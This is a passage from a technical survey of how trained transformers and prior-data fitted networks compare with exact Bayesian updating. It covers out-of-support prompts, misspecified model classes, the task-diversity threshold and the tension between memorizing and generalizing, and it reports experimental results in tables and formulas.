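Reizinger and colleagues tested this with strings that follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no training string starts that way, but a continuation can still make the counts equal. Over 20 training runs, transformers completed such prompts with equal counts in 43.7% of cases on average, compared with none before training. The researchers also trained two other models with an extra loss term, using helpful examples for one and poisoned examples for the other. All three kinds reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often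 they made the counts equal.

The ordinary training loss therefore cannot explain the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive biases, the tendencies of the architecture and training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) reports that the best architecture depended on the task in similar tests on simple formal languages. It cautions that such languages are far from natural language.

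Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, examine prompts whose instruction never occurred with the intended task in training. In one example, a prompt uses "revert" in the Indian English sense of "reply", but the model has mostly seen the word in code, where it means "undo". They point out that log loss does not constrain forecasts for prompts of probability zero, and that the architecture determines those forecasts.

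Fitting every training prompt perfectly would not remove this freedom, even if the network were also a smooth function of its input. Suppose $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the embeddings of the training instructions, meaning the vectors that represent them inside the network, and $b$ is the embedding of a new instruction. The polynomial

$$q(E)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\|E-a_j\|^2}{\|b-a_j\|^2}$$

is 0 at every training instruction and 1 at the new one. Adding a multiple of it to one of the network's output scores leaves every training forecast unchanged, but it can change the forecast at $b$ drastically. Tong and colleagues do not claim that a transformer could represent this polynomial exactly. Their example shows that a perfect fit and smoothness are not enough to determine the forecast, but not that real networks behave erratically.

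Demonstrations in the prompt can make an unfamiliar instruction matter less. To analyze this, Tong and colleagues choose a reference predictor that smoothly extends the evidence from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones. Under this reference, one unfamiliar instruction changes the posterior odds between tasks by a fixed factor, however often the prompt repeats it. Each informative demonstration changes the odds again, so enough demonstrations identify the task. If every demonstration comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, the factors from the instructions accumulate too, and more demonstrations may not help.

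Trained networks followed this reference only near familiar instructions. Tong and colleagues trained five small transformers on three tasks in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed value. They then moved an instruction's embedding away from a familiar one and recorded the largest difference between the network's probabilities and the reference's. The table gives averages over the five networks, with distance in units of the typical separation between familiar instructions.

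| Distance | Gap with 1 demonstration | Gap with 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

At distances of 1 or more, the gap was larger with 64 demonstrations than with one. The reference is only one of many possible extensions, so a large gap does not by itself mean that the network's forecasts were poor. But it does mean that a guarantee for the reference is little help in predicting how the network behaves this far from its training data.

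### Five parts of the error in use

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, divide a PFN's error in use into five terms. They compare the network's log loss with that of an oracle that knows the true process behind each dataset. The difference is

$$\text{coverage}+\lambda\,\big(\text{amortization}+\text{context}+\text{transport}\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}.$$

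A case is a process together with a context size. Here $\lambda$ is the share of cases in use that the training prior could produce if it were reweighted, and $1-\lambda$ is the share with probability zero under the prior.

| Term | What it measures | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Average KL divergence from the true process to the closest hypothesis in the class | No |
| Amortization | Average KL divergence from the exact Bayesian predictor to the network, over the training prior | No |
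| Context | Loss of the exact Bayesian predictor, over the training prior, because a finite context leaves it unsure of the process | No |
| Transport | Change in loss because the cases in use have different frequencies from those in training | Yes |
| Off-support | The network's loss beyond that of the closest hypothesis, on cases outside the prior | Yes |

Training controls only the amortization term. The coverage and context terms do not depend on the network. The transport and off-support terms depend on both the network and how people will use it, which is unknown at training time. A lower training loss is therefore evidence of improvement only in the amortization term, which has weight $\lambda$.

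The transport term can matter even when the class contains the true process. For a user who has only the rare 0.8 coins from the earlier example, the coverage term is zero, but losses will still be higher than in training. The transport term is negative when most of the cases in use are ones the network handles well.

In Huszár's example, every case in use is a fair coin, so $\lambda=0$ and the amortization term drops out. The coverage term is 0.059 nats, the divergence from a fair coin to either hypothesis. After 256 tosses, the off-support term is −0.009 for the network that follows exact updating, −0.057 for the network that forecasts one half, and 1.49 for the network that forecasts 0.99. The negative value for exact updating comes from runs where the posterior still gives substantial weight to both hypotheses, so the forecast is closer to one half than either hypothesis is.

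The off-support term can offset the coverage term but not exceed it, since no forecaster has a lower expected loss than the oracle. The network's regret can therefore be below 0.059 nats even when the class is wrong. Hülskamp and colleagues say that measuring the coverage, transport and off-support terms for PFNs remains an open problem. The oracle used in the decomposition isn't available for real data, and nobody knows what share of real tables a synthetic prior can express.

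### How much trained networks vary

Comparing several networks trained in the same way can show what training leaves open. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks, differing only in their random seed, to give input 0 the label 0 and input 1 the label 1. All 100 learned both labels, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely.

The researchers then repeated the training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the inputs, and the networks agreed much more closely. With the noise, every input has positive probability density, so Bayes' rule determines the label probabilities everywhere. The exact probability of label 1 is below 1% at an input of 0.45 and above 99% at 0.55. Only about one noisy input in 30,000 falls between 0.4 and 0.6, so the noise may help mainly by extending the training data on either side of the gap. The networks were plain classifiers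 that read one input at a time, so they are weak evidence about how much sequence models vary.

Müller and colleagues also tested a PFN trained on the one-step functions described earlier, using data that became less and less likely under this prior. The network stayed close to the exact posterior predictive while the data were fairly likely, but then began to predict values like those of the nearest data points. Every dataset had positive probability, so Bayes' rule still gave an answer, but the network no longer followed it. Departing from the exact forecast does not always make predictions less accurate, since that forecast can be much too flat when no single step fits the data. This was a single illustrative case, and a PFN with another architecture might make different predictions for such unlikely data.

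Hülskamp and colleagues measured a similar departure on a harder problem. They trained PFNs on tables whose labels came from small random neural networks. They then compared the PFNs' predictions with an approximation of the exact posterior predictive from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a much slower method that draws samples from the posterior. On data like the training data, the PFNs came very close to this approximation. The researchers then multiplied the input features by 1.5, 2 or 3 but left the rules that produce the labels unchanged, so the true rule was still in the model class and the exact posterior predictive was still the right target.

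At every context size from 64 rows up, the PFN's excess loss over the sampling method grew as the features moved further from their usual range. With 4,096 rows, this excess was larger than the sampling method's own loss from not knowing the true rule. No hypothesis was missing, so misspecification cannot explain the result. The network had learned to approximate Bayes' rule well only on inputs that were common in training. The frequency of each table size in training also affected loss more on inputs outside the usual range than on ordinary ones.

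Nobody can compute the exact answer for the priors behind current table-prediction systems, so the same researchers compared independently trained networks with one another, using TabICLv2, an openly available PFN for tables. With more training datasets, the part of the error due to limited training data fell steadily, by a factor of 30 to 50 over the range they tested. Disagreement between the networks fell at first, then leveled off. On real tables, two small networks predicted different classes for 9.1% of test rows after about 10,000 training datasets and for 7.6% at the largest scale. Increasing the network from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced the rate from 7.5% to 5.9%. The remaining disagreement was concentrated in a small share of the predictions.

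Disagreement was also higher on tables outside the training prior. Hülskamp and colleagues ran eight full-size networks on 30 real datasets within the prior's limits on table size and number of classes, and on 38 that exceeded those limits or had test rows from a later period or different groups than the training rows. Two networks chose different classes at a median rate of 1.0% on the first set and 2.2% on the second, a difference that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.06). A more sensitive measure, which compares the full forecast probabilities, rose from 0.0011 to 0.0043 nats, a difference that chance explains poorly (p = 0.00014).

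The direction of the result fits the idea that training constrains networks less outside the prior. But the two sets also differ in their median number of features, which was 20 in the first and 152 in the second, and some datasets in the second may be harder to predict. A real dataset that meets the size limits may also still come from a process outside the class.

Agreement between networks is not evidence that they are right. The average error of several networks equals the error of their averaged forecast plus a term for how much they differ. Their disagreement measures only that second term, which averaging removes. The averaged forecast can still have a large error when all the networks have the same limitation.

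Müller and colleagues describe a PFN trained on coins with biases from 0.01 to 0.99. The exact forecast for heads is about 0.66 after one head and 0.91 after ten heads in a row, but the PFN's forecast stayed the same however many heads it saw. Its architecture takes weighted averages over the context without using position, and an average of identical inputs doesn't depend on how many there are. Another PFN with this architecture would have the same problem whatever its random seed, even though all these contexts have positive probability in training.

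## When do trained transformers make the same errors as exact Bayesian updating?

When the model class is wrong, an experimenter can often calculate the size of the errors that exact Bayesian updating will make, then check whether a trained network makes them too. In the most precise test of this kind, Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences with a particular structure, calculated the loss the exact Bayesian predictor must incur on sequences without it, and compared that loss with the transformers' losses.

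### Tokens with two independent parts

The main source has 64 tokens. A fixed table assigns each token a different pair $(u,v)$, where $u$ and $v$ each take one of eight values. $u$ and $v$ follow independent Markov chains, so the next value of each depends only on its own current value.

Each chain has a transition matrix, an 8 × 8 table with the probability of every next value given every current one. Both matrices are new in every training sequence. A number called depth controls how predictable a chain is. Feder and Urbanke make each row of a depth-$L$ matrix by multiplying $L$ random probability vectors entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to one. All possible rows are equally likely at depth 1, but at greater depths a few values usually hold most of the probability. In training, the depth of each chain varies between 1 and 8.

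Knowing this structure greatly reduces the data needed, because two chains with eight values each have only 2 × 8 × 7 = 112 free probabilities, while an arbitrary Markov chain on 64 tokens has 64 × 63 = 4,032. The exact Bayesian predictor is given the table and the training prior, but it infers the matrices from the sequence by averaging over all possible matrices and depths.

The main transformer had two layers and about 544,000 weights, and it trained on 6.4 million sequences. On new sequences from the same source, it came close to the exact predictor. When both chains had depth 1, its regret after 1,024 tokens was 0.076 bits per token relative to a forecaster that knows the matrices, compared with 0.072 for the exact predictor.

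### A hidden relabeling

In the mismatch test, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the 64 labels at random and kept the new labels fixed for the whole sequence. The process is as predictable as before for anyone who knows the new labels. But the exact predictor still uses the old table to split each token into two parts, and those parts no longer follow independent chains, even though every hypothesis in the model class assumes they do.

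The permanent excess loss follows from the theory of the best-in-class hypothesis. Let $(U,V)$ be the two parts of the current token under the old table, and $(U',V')$ those of the next token. Every hypothesis assigns the next pair a probability of the form $A(U'\mid U)\,B(V'\mid V)$. The logarithm of this product is a sum, so the best $A$ and the best $B$ can be chosen independently. The best $A$ contains the true long-run frequencies of $U'$ after each value of $U$, and the best $B$ does the same for $V$.

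As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on these two matrices and the log loss approaches $H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)$. Here $H$ is conditional entropy, the lowest average log loss anyone can achieve when forecasting one quantity from another. A forecaster who knows the real process loses only $H(U',V'\mid U,V)$, so the permanent regret is the difference between the two:

$$R_\infty=\underbrace{H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)}_{\text{loss of exact updating}}-\underbrace{H(U',V'\mid U,V)}_{\text{lowest possible loss}}.$$

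This difference is the information that the model class cannot use. It includes any information in the current $v$ about the next $u$, any information in the current $u$ about the next $v$, and any remaining dependence between the next $u$ and the next $v$.

Feder and Urbanke calculated the limit from the test sources alone. At depths (4,4), the two separate entropies add up to 5.345 bits on average and the joint entropy is 3.108 bits, so the permanent regret is 2.237 bits per token. At depths (1,1), the figures are 5.921 and 4.955, so the regret is 0.966. A uniform guess among 64 tokens loses exactly 6 bits, so at depths (1,1) exact updating, which eventually loses 5.921 bits per token, is barely better than guessing.

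The table gives regret in bits per token, with the last two columns measured after 1,024 tokens.

| Depths | Predicted limit | Exact Bayesian predictor | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.966 | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| (4,4) | 2.237 | 2.299 | 2.309 |

The exact predictor is still above its limit by 0.073 bits in the first row and 0.062 in the second. These amounts almost equal its regret with the original labels, 0.072 and 0.062, so they probably arise because it has not yet learned the matrices. The rest of its regret would remain at any sequence length.

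Two predictors can have the same average loss and still make different forecasts, so Feder and Urbanke also measured the KL divergence from the exact predictor's forecasts to the transformer's. The divergence was below 0.005 bits after 1,024 tokens, so the transformer was making nearly the same wrong forecasts as the exact predictor.

Agreement was much weaker early in the sequence. After 32 tokens, the two-layer transformer had a loss 0.320 bits higher than the exact predictor's at depths (1,1) and 0.209 bits higher at (4,4). For two four-layer transformers, these gaps were about 0.09 and 0.06 bits. At depths (1,1), the two-layer transformer's forecasts had a KL divergence of 0.080 bits from the exact ones, a quarter of the gap in loss. The divergence and the gap would be equal on average on data from the training prior, but outside the model class, a small departure from the exact forecast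 can raise the loss by much more than the divergence.

The length of the sequence may explain why agreement was so good by the end. After 1,024 tokens, the sequence contains about 128 transitions out of each value of $u$ and each value of $v$. The prior then matters little, and the exact forecast is close to the product of two observed frequencies. A network that counts the transitions of each part separately can reproduce this forecast whatever the frequencies are. After 32 tokens, there are only about four transitions per value, so the prior has much more influence.

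### A change in the middle of the sequence

A second test keeps the original labels but switches one or both chains to new transition matrices after 256 tokens, with nothing in the sequence to mark the change. Every hypothesis in the model class has fixed transition matrices, so exact updating pools transitions from before and after the switch. The table shows the regret in bits per token after 1,024 tokens at depths (4,4).

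| Chains that changed | Exact Bayesian predictor | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| One | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Both | 0.417 | 0.416 |

The old data still make the exact predictor's predictions worse after 768 tokens from the new matrices. On a sequence that never changes, the exact predictor needs only about 725 tokens to reduce its regret to 0.1 bits, so it would do better if it could discard everything before the change.

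Feder and Urbanke also predicted that changing both chains would add twice as much regret as changing one, because KL divergence adds up over independent parts. Changing one chain added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, so changing both should add 0.345, and the measured increase was 0.350. This tests only the doubling, because the 0.345 comes from the transformer's own result for one change. Any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would pass. The size of the increase is better evidence that the transformer follows Bayes' rule, because it is close to the 0.355 bits that changing both chains added for the exact predictor.

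### A coin with a bias of 0.4

The coin models are a harder test, because the exact forecast for the 0.2 and 0.8 coins is nearly always close to 0.2 or 0.8 rather than to the observed frequency. Feder and Urbanke gave a coin with a bias of 0.4 to the transformer trained on these two coins. They also tested a transformer trained on every bias from 0 to 1. In another test, the coin's bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. The table gives the regret in bits after 256 tosses.

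| Training coins | Test coin | Exact Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.151 | 0.130 |
| All biases | 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2, then 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.598 |
| All biases | 0.2, then 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.276 |

In the first row, the transformer did only slightly better than exact updating. Its regret matched that of a constant forecast of about 0.21, and the exact predictor settles on 0.2, so the transformer made most of the same error. The same two hypotheses could have produced a perfect forecast, since a weight of 2/3 on the 0.2 coin and 1/3 on the 0.8 coin gives exactly 0.4.

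The network could hardly have learned this error directly from training examples. A coin with a 0.4 chance of heads is most likely to give 102 heads in 256 tosses. About one in 11 trillion training sequences would have that count, and the network trained on 1.28 million. It apparently learned a rule from ordinary counts that still gave roughly the Bayesian answer on counts far outside its training data.

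This comes close to the experiment that Huszár proposed in *A Research Question*, with training coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3 and a fair test coin, but it does not settle the question. A bias of 0.4 is closer to 0.2 than to 0.8, while Huszár's fair coin is equally far from both training coins, so a network might follow Bayes' rule in one case and not in the other. Feder and Urbanke also trained only one network for each set of coins.

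Departing from Bayes' rule outside the model class can help at one point in a sequence and hurt at another. In this case, the coin's bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. The first 128 tosses give about 77 more tails than heads, and it takes about 128 tosses of the 0.8 coin to bring the odds back to even. The transformer's regret was 0.17 bits lower than the exact predictor's after 228 tosses, but 0.03 bits higher after 256.

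### Steps, sines and lines

Müller and colleagues also found that PFNs trained on simple functions matched exact Bayesian updating in some cases and departed from it in others. Each training dataset contained noisy points from one random function. The set of possible functions was finite, so they could compute the exact posterior predictive and compare it with the network's average forecast.

In the first experiment, every training function was a single upward step with a random position and size. Given points along a sloping line, the network predicted a smooth rise, although it had never trained on a smooth function. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result because many different steps could have produced the points, and the average of steps at different positions rises gradually.

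Müller and colleagues next trained a network on sine curves that had the same frequency and height but started at different points in their cycle. When the data came from a sine of another frequency, the network and the exact predictor both predicted a nearly flat line. They attribute this to high posterior uncertainty about where the curve starts, which makes the peaks of some hypotheses cancel the troughs of others. But if one starting point fits even slightly better than the rest, exact updating will settle on it given enough data, so a flat forecast like this may be temporary.

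A third network trained on an equal mix of level sine curves and sloping straight lines. Given a sine curve with a slight slope, it forecast a sloping sine, again much as the exact predictor did. No single hypothesis has both a wave and a slope, but the average of a sine and a line does. This average can't fit the curve perfectly, because every training sine has the same height and any weight on the lines makes the waves smaller. Longer training brought the network closer to the exact forecast, with diminishing returns. As the slope increased, the eight best networks all forecast larger waves than the exact predictor did, which Müller and colleagues attribute to a bias in the architecture.

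With more data points, the network and the exact predictor disagreed. The exact posterior concentrated on a false hypothesis and its forecast got worse, while the network kept predicting a sloping sine. Müller and colleagues correctly count this as an approximation error, but it also improved the forecast. The context length did not exceed those in training, so an unfamiliar length doesn't explain the disagreement.

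Another network, trained on functions with a single step, made the same error as exact Bayesian updating on data that step up and later back down. Both forecasts were much too flat, although a mixture of two training functions would have had the right average.

These results show that exact updating can predict a network's surprising generalizations as well as its errors. But they come from plots of a few chosen datasets, so they do not show how often networks and exact updating agree. The comparisons also use average forecasts, and a network's average could match the one from exact updating even if its uncertainty is wrong.

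### Mixing functions and choosing between them

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) had earlier reached a more pessimistic conclusion about lines and sines. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, they trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on both kinds of function, and it predicted each kind well. When they gave it points from a weighted sum of a line and a sine, its predictions were reasonable if one dominated but erratic if both contributed substantially. They concluded that in-context learning depends more on what the training data cover than on any general ability to extrapolate.

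Müller and colleagues replied that such combinations are possible and that the posterior predictive implies them. The two results conflict less than this reply suggests. Müller and colleagues used a slight slope, and Yadlowsky and colleagues also found reasonable predictions near the training functions. The main experiments by Yadlowsky and colleagues had no noise. Without noise, a few points from the sum of a line and a sine rule out every training function, so the context has probability zero and Bayes' rule gives no forecast. Müller and colleagues included noise, which gives every context a positive probability. But noise may not account for the whole difference, because Yadlowsky and colleagues reported similar findings when they added it.

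Another of their failures came from the rarity of some frequencies in training, not from misspecification. They drew the frequency of each training sine from a distribution with a mean of 1, in which frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 came up less than once in ten million draws. The transformer's predictions broke down at extreme frequencies. Exact updating could have learned these frequencies from enough points, because they are still in the model class.

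Yadlowsky and colleagues had more success with two classes of linear functions, one with 20 nonzero coefficients and one with two. A transformer trained on an equal mix did about as well on each class as a specialist trained only on that class. For functions with an intermediate number of nonzero coefficients, its predictions fell between those of the two specialists. Exact updating would also give intermediate predictions whenever the data left substantial probability on both classes.

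Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested functions much further from training. They trained three transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, one each on linear functions, quadratic functions and functions computed by small neural networks, and tested each on the other two classes. With enough examples, a transformer's error came close to that of a function from its own training class fitted directly to those examples. That error can be large. For instance, the best linear fit to the quadratic functions in this experiment predicts zero everywhere.

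The error of the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also peaked at exactly 20 examples, as it does for ordinary linear regression. These functions have 20 coefficients, so with 20 examples there is exactly one perfect fit, and that fit is badly distorted if the data contain variation these functions can't explain.

The training data had no noise, so once there are more than 20 examples from the wrong class, no training function fits them all. The context then has probability zero, and Bayes' rule gives no forecast. The transformers still behaved roughly as exact updating would if the data had a little noise, which is a sensible extension that neither training nor Bayes' rule required.

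Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three classes together and tested it on four new kinds of function, including cubic functions and small neural networks with a different activation function. Each time, it did about as well as the best of the three transformers trained on a single class, which was always the one trained on small neural networks. They describe this as a preference for training functions with a low error on the context. Exact updating also favors these functions, because under Gaussian noise a lower squared error means a higher likelihood.

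They proved a version of this result for mixtures of linear tasks. When one task has lower error on the context than another and its training inputs are closer to those in the context, its weight increases relative to the other's. The proof needs strong conditions, including that the inputs in the context spread perfectly evenly in every direction. The experiments support the general claim better, although they compare average errors rather than the forecasts.

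Wang and colleagues looked for the same behavior in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from 2024. They gave it sentences that it could classify by sentiment, subject or location, and replaced the class names with meaningless strings. As the number of examples grew, the model increasingly followed the criterion used to label them. It did little better than chance when the rule was a random linear map from words to ten labels. A small transformer trained on such maps learned to do the task, so the examples contained enough information. The Llama results are weak evidence about larger and newer language models.

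### Matching forecasts and the computation behind them

Some experiments compare transformers with exact Bayesian updating on more than loss. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) trained a transformer on linear functions of ten inputs, with coefficients drawn from one of two Gaussian distributions. They collected its predictions at 20 new inputs and solved for the coefficients those predictions implied. These were almost identical to the exact Bayesian coefficients at every context length. This test was inside the model class, but Panwar and colleagues found departures from exact updating on new classes of function.

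Even identical forecasts do not show that a network computes a posterior. Take the transformer trained on coins of every bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the exact forecast for another head is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

A Bayesian forecasts the next coin toss by averaging over all possible biases, but a network could make the same forecast by counting heads and tosses and applying a formula, without representing a probability for each bias. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that transformers work this way, with attention collecting counts and later layers turning them into a forecast. They state that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

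Another of their experiments makes it especially hard to believe that the network goes through the hypotheses one by one. Each of its 16 tokens stands for a pair, but the table linking tokens to pairs is hidden and changes with every sequence. The exact predictor sums over 259,459,200 essentially different tables. Two eight-layer transformers came within 0.0024 bits of it after 1,024 tokens. They had at most 26 million weights and no way to check every table, so they must have used some shortcut.

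The shortcut worked less well after 256 tokens, when the gap was between 0.022 and 0.025 bits. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the hardest contexts to imitate are those where the data have ruled out many tables without singling one out. Two-layer transformers did much worse, with regret of 0.143 and 0.134 bits after 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.038 for the exact predictor and 0.124 for a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. A network can therefore differ from exact updating because it is too small, even when its model class is correct.

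How a network arrives at its forecasts matters most outside the model class. If it computed the likelihood of every hypothesis and combined them correctly, it would make the same errors as exact updating on any context with positive probability. A network that learned a map from counts to forecasts will make the same errors only where that map still matches exact updating on counts unlike those in training. Learning such a map would explain why the transformer trained on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins followed exact updating closely in training but only roughly on a coin with a bias of 0.4.

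Evidence about how a model computes its forecasts has to come from inside the network. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained models on small tasks with known posteriors and examined their internal vectors. Some of these vectors lay along a low-dimensional surface, and their position on it depended on the entropy of the posterior, which measures how uncertain an exact Bayesian would be. This suggests the models represented uncertainty in some form, but it does not show that their forecasts depended on this representation. A direct test would be to move the vectors along the surface and check whether the forecasts change as Bayes' rule predicts.

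Feder and Urbanke expect the results of all four of their tests to carry over to language models. On text unlike the training data, some of the extra loss should remain however long the prompt is. After a shift within a prompt, a model should adapt as slowly as a predictor that assumes nothing has changed. The other two tests use processes inside the model class. One measures when a model can forecast well after a token before it has seen what follows that token, and the other measures when copying an earlier continuation starts to help. Their evidence comes only from synthetic sequences with at most 64 kinds of token. They also expect models to stop matching exact updating when training sequences are not fresh draws from a stable family of processes.

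## When do trained transformers learn processes that their training prior excludes?

A transformer can sometimes learn a new process from its context much better than exact Bayesian updating on its training prior would. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that this depends on how many different processes the training data contain. They used linear regression, where simple formulas give both the exact Bayesian prediction and the best prediction for a new process.

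### A finite list of regression tasks

Each task is a weight vector $w$ with eight components. Inputs $x$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and outputs are $y=w^\top x+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. The transformer reads 16 input-output pairs from one task and predicts each output from the pairs before it. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard normal distribution. They generated every training sequence from one of these vectors, with fresh inputs and noise. They tested the transformer on new weight vectors drawn from the same normal distribution.

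The model class is therefore a list of $M$ vectors, and a new vector lies outside it. Training minimized squared error, so the ideal prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive. For the list, this is $\hat w_{\text{list}}^\top x$, with

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad S_i=\sum_{j}\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2.$$

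This is an average of the listed vectors, in which a vector counts for less the worse it fits the context. If any weight vector is possible and the prior is the standard normal distribution, the ideal prediction instead uses

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and outputs seen so far. Statisticians know this as ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

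The two formulas give very different results for a new vector $w$. The KL divergence from the true process to a listed vector is $\|w-w^{(i)}\|^2/2\sigma^2$, so exact updating on the list eventually converges to the nearest listed vector. Even with 32,768 vectors on the list, using the nearest one typically adds about 0.8 to the squared error of each prediction. Ridge regression adds only about 0.3 after 15 examples, and less as it sees more.

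With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers closely matched the list formula, predicting well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their error on new tasks fell toward ridge regression's, much faster than the list formula's error did. This change was gradual, but Raventós and colleagues found a sharper one when they kept the list fixed and varied the amount of training. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, more training moved the predictions away from ridge regression, but with 32,768 or more, it moved them closer, on training tasks as well as new ones. They call the point where this effect reverses, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the task-diversity threshold.

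The result is surprising because the list formula has the lowest possible training loss. Low training loss doesn't determine how a network behaves on unlikely contexts, but these transformers also did slightly worse than the list formula on the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks succeed because they store each listed vector imprecisely. They replaced each vector with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better than this blurred list, so this simple kind of imprecise storage does not explain their success.

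The training list also does not need to cover the space of tasks densely. When the number of dimensions rose from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only from roughly 16,000 tasks to roughly 65,000. In 32 dimensions, the nearest of 65,536 listed vectors typically leaves about 60% of the variance of a new linear function unexplained, compared with about 10% for 32,768 vectors in 8 dimensions.

### What "non-Bayesian" means here

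Raventós and colleagues call the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because it differs from the exact Bayesian predictor for the training tasks. But ridge regression is the exact Bayesian predictor under a wider prior, the normal distribution from which those tasks were drawn. A transformer that matches ridge regression updates as if it had trained on fresh tasks from that distribution. The wider prior includes new weight vectors, so they are not a case of misspecification relative to it.

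The experiment doesn't settle whether the transformers' forecasts are coherent, as ridge regression's are. The comparison with ridge regression supports this for average predictions, but the transformers output no uncertainty to check. The experiment also doesn't explain why training on a finite list leads to this particular wider prior, even though the list formula fits the training data better.

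### Simple strategies first

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, answer the second question with a trade-off between loss and complexity. They compare transformers with a memorizing predictor, which is the exact Bayesian predictor for the listed tasks, and a generalizing predictor, which uses the distribution the researchers drew the list from. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better but must store every task, while the generalizing predictor's complexity doesn't depend on the length of the list.

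Their model treats training as a second level of Bayesian inference, in which the hypotheses are the two predictors and the prior favors the simpler one. The log-odds of the memorizing predictor after $N$ training steps are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average training loss and $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The exponent $1-\alpha$ is below one because they assume training has diminishing returns. They predict a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorizing one.

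Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the transformer generalizes. If training goes on long enough, the loss advantage should overtake the penalty. The two are equal at

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

A longer list raises $\Delta K$ and usually lowers $\Delta L$, so the transformer returns to memorizing much later. If $\alpha$ were one half, for example, doubling the ratio $\Delta K/\Delta L$ would quadruple the time. On this account, a task-diversity threshold appears because researchers stop training before $N^*$. If the two predictors' forecasts become nearly identical, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the transformer may never return to memorizing.

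Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on linear regression, classification and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. With only three fitted constants per setting, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression transformers' predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time to memorization grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, although the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve.

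This is strong evidence that the two predictors and the balance between them describe what the networks do, but only on sequences from training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues leave extending the model to new tasks for later work. Their complexity measure also accounts for which computations are easy for a transformer only through a fitted exponent.

### Generalization that disappears

Panwar and colleagues had already observed a return to memorizing, which they call forgetting. They trained transformers on the regression problem from Raventós and colleagues and followed the loss on new tasks throughout training. The result depended on the number of training tasks:

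| Training tasks | Loss on new tasks during training |
|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never becomes good |
| 16 to 64 | Improves somewhat and stays there |
| 128 to 2,048 | Falls to the level of ridge regression, then rises again |
| 4,096 or more | Falls to the level of ridge regression and stays there |

In the third row, the final transformers were somewhere between the list formula and ridge regression. An earlier checkpoint would have done better on new tasks, even though its training loss was higher. Someone who monitored only performance on training tasks would have missed the decline on new tasks.

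The last row starts well below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported. The two groups used different criteria, and a transformer can still perform about as well as ridge regression while its predictions slowly move away from those of ridge regression.

It is less clear whether generalization lasts when there are many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that more training brought transformers in this setting closer to ridge regression, at least up to a million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers in the urn task drifted slowly toward memorizing even when the list was long, and they present this as a disagreement with the earlier result. The settings differ, so both observations could be right.

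### A race and a limit on memory

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer a way to reconcile them. They trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains and tested them on new chains. The networks first learned to predict from the overall frequencies of the states. What they learned next depended on the number of training chains, changing at about 94 chains and again at about 7,000.

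A network trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them without first learning to generalize. With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it learned to generalize to new chains but later memorized the training chains. With more than about 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to keep generalizing however long training continues.

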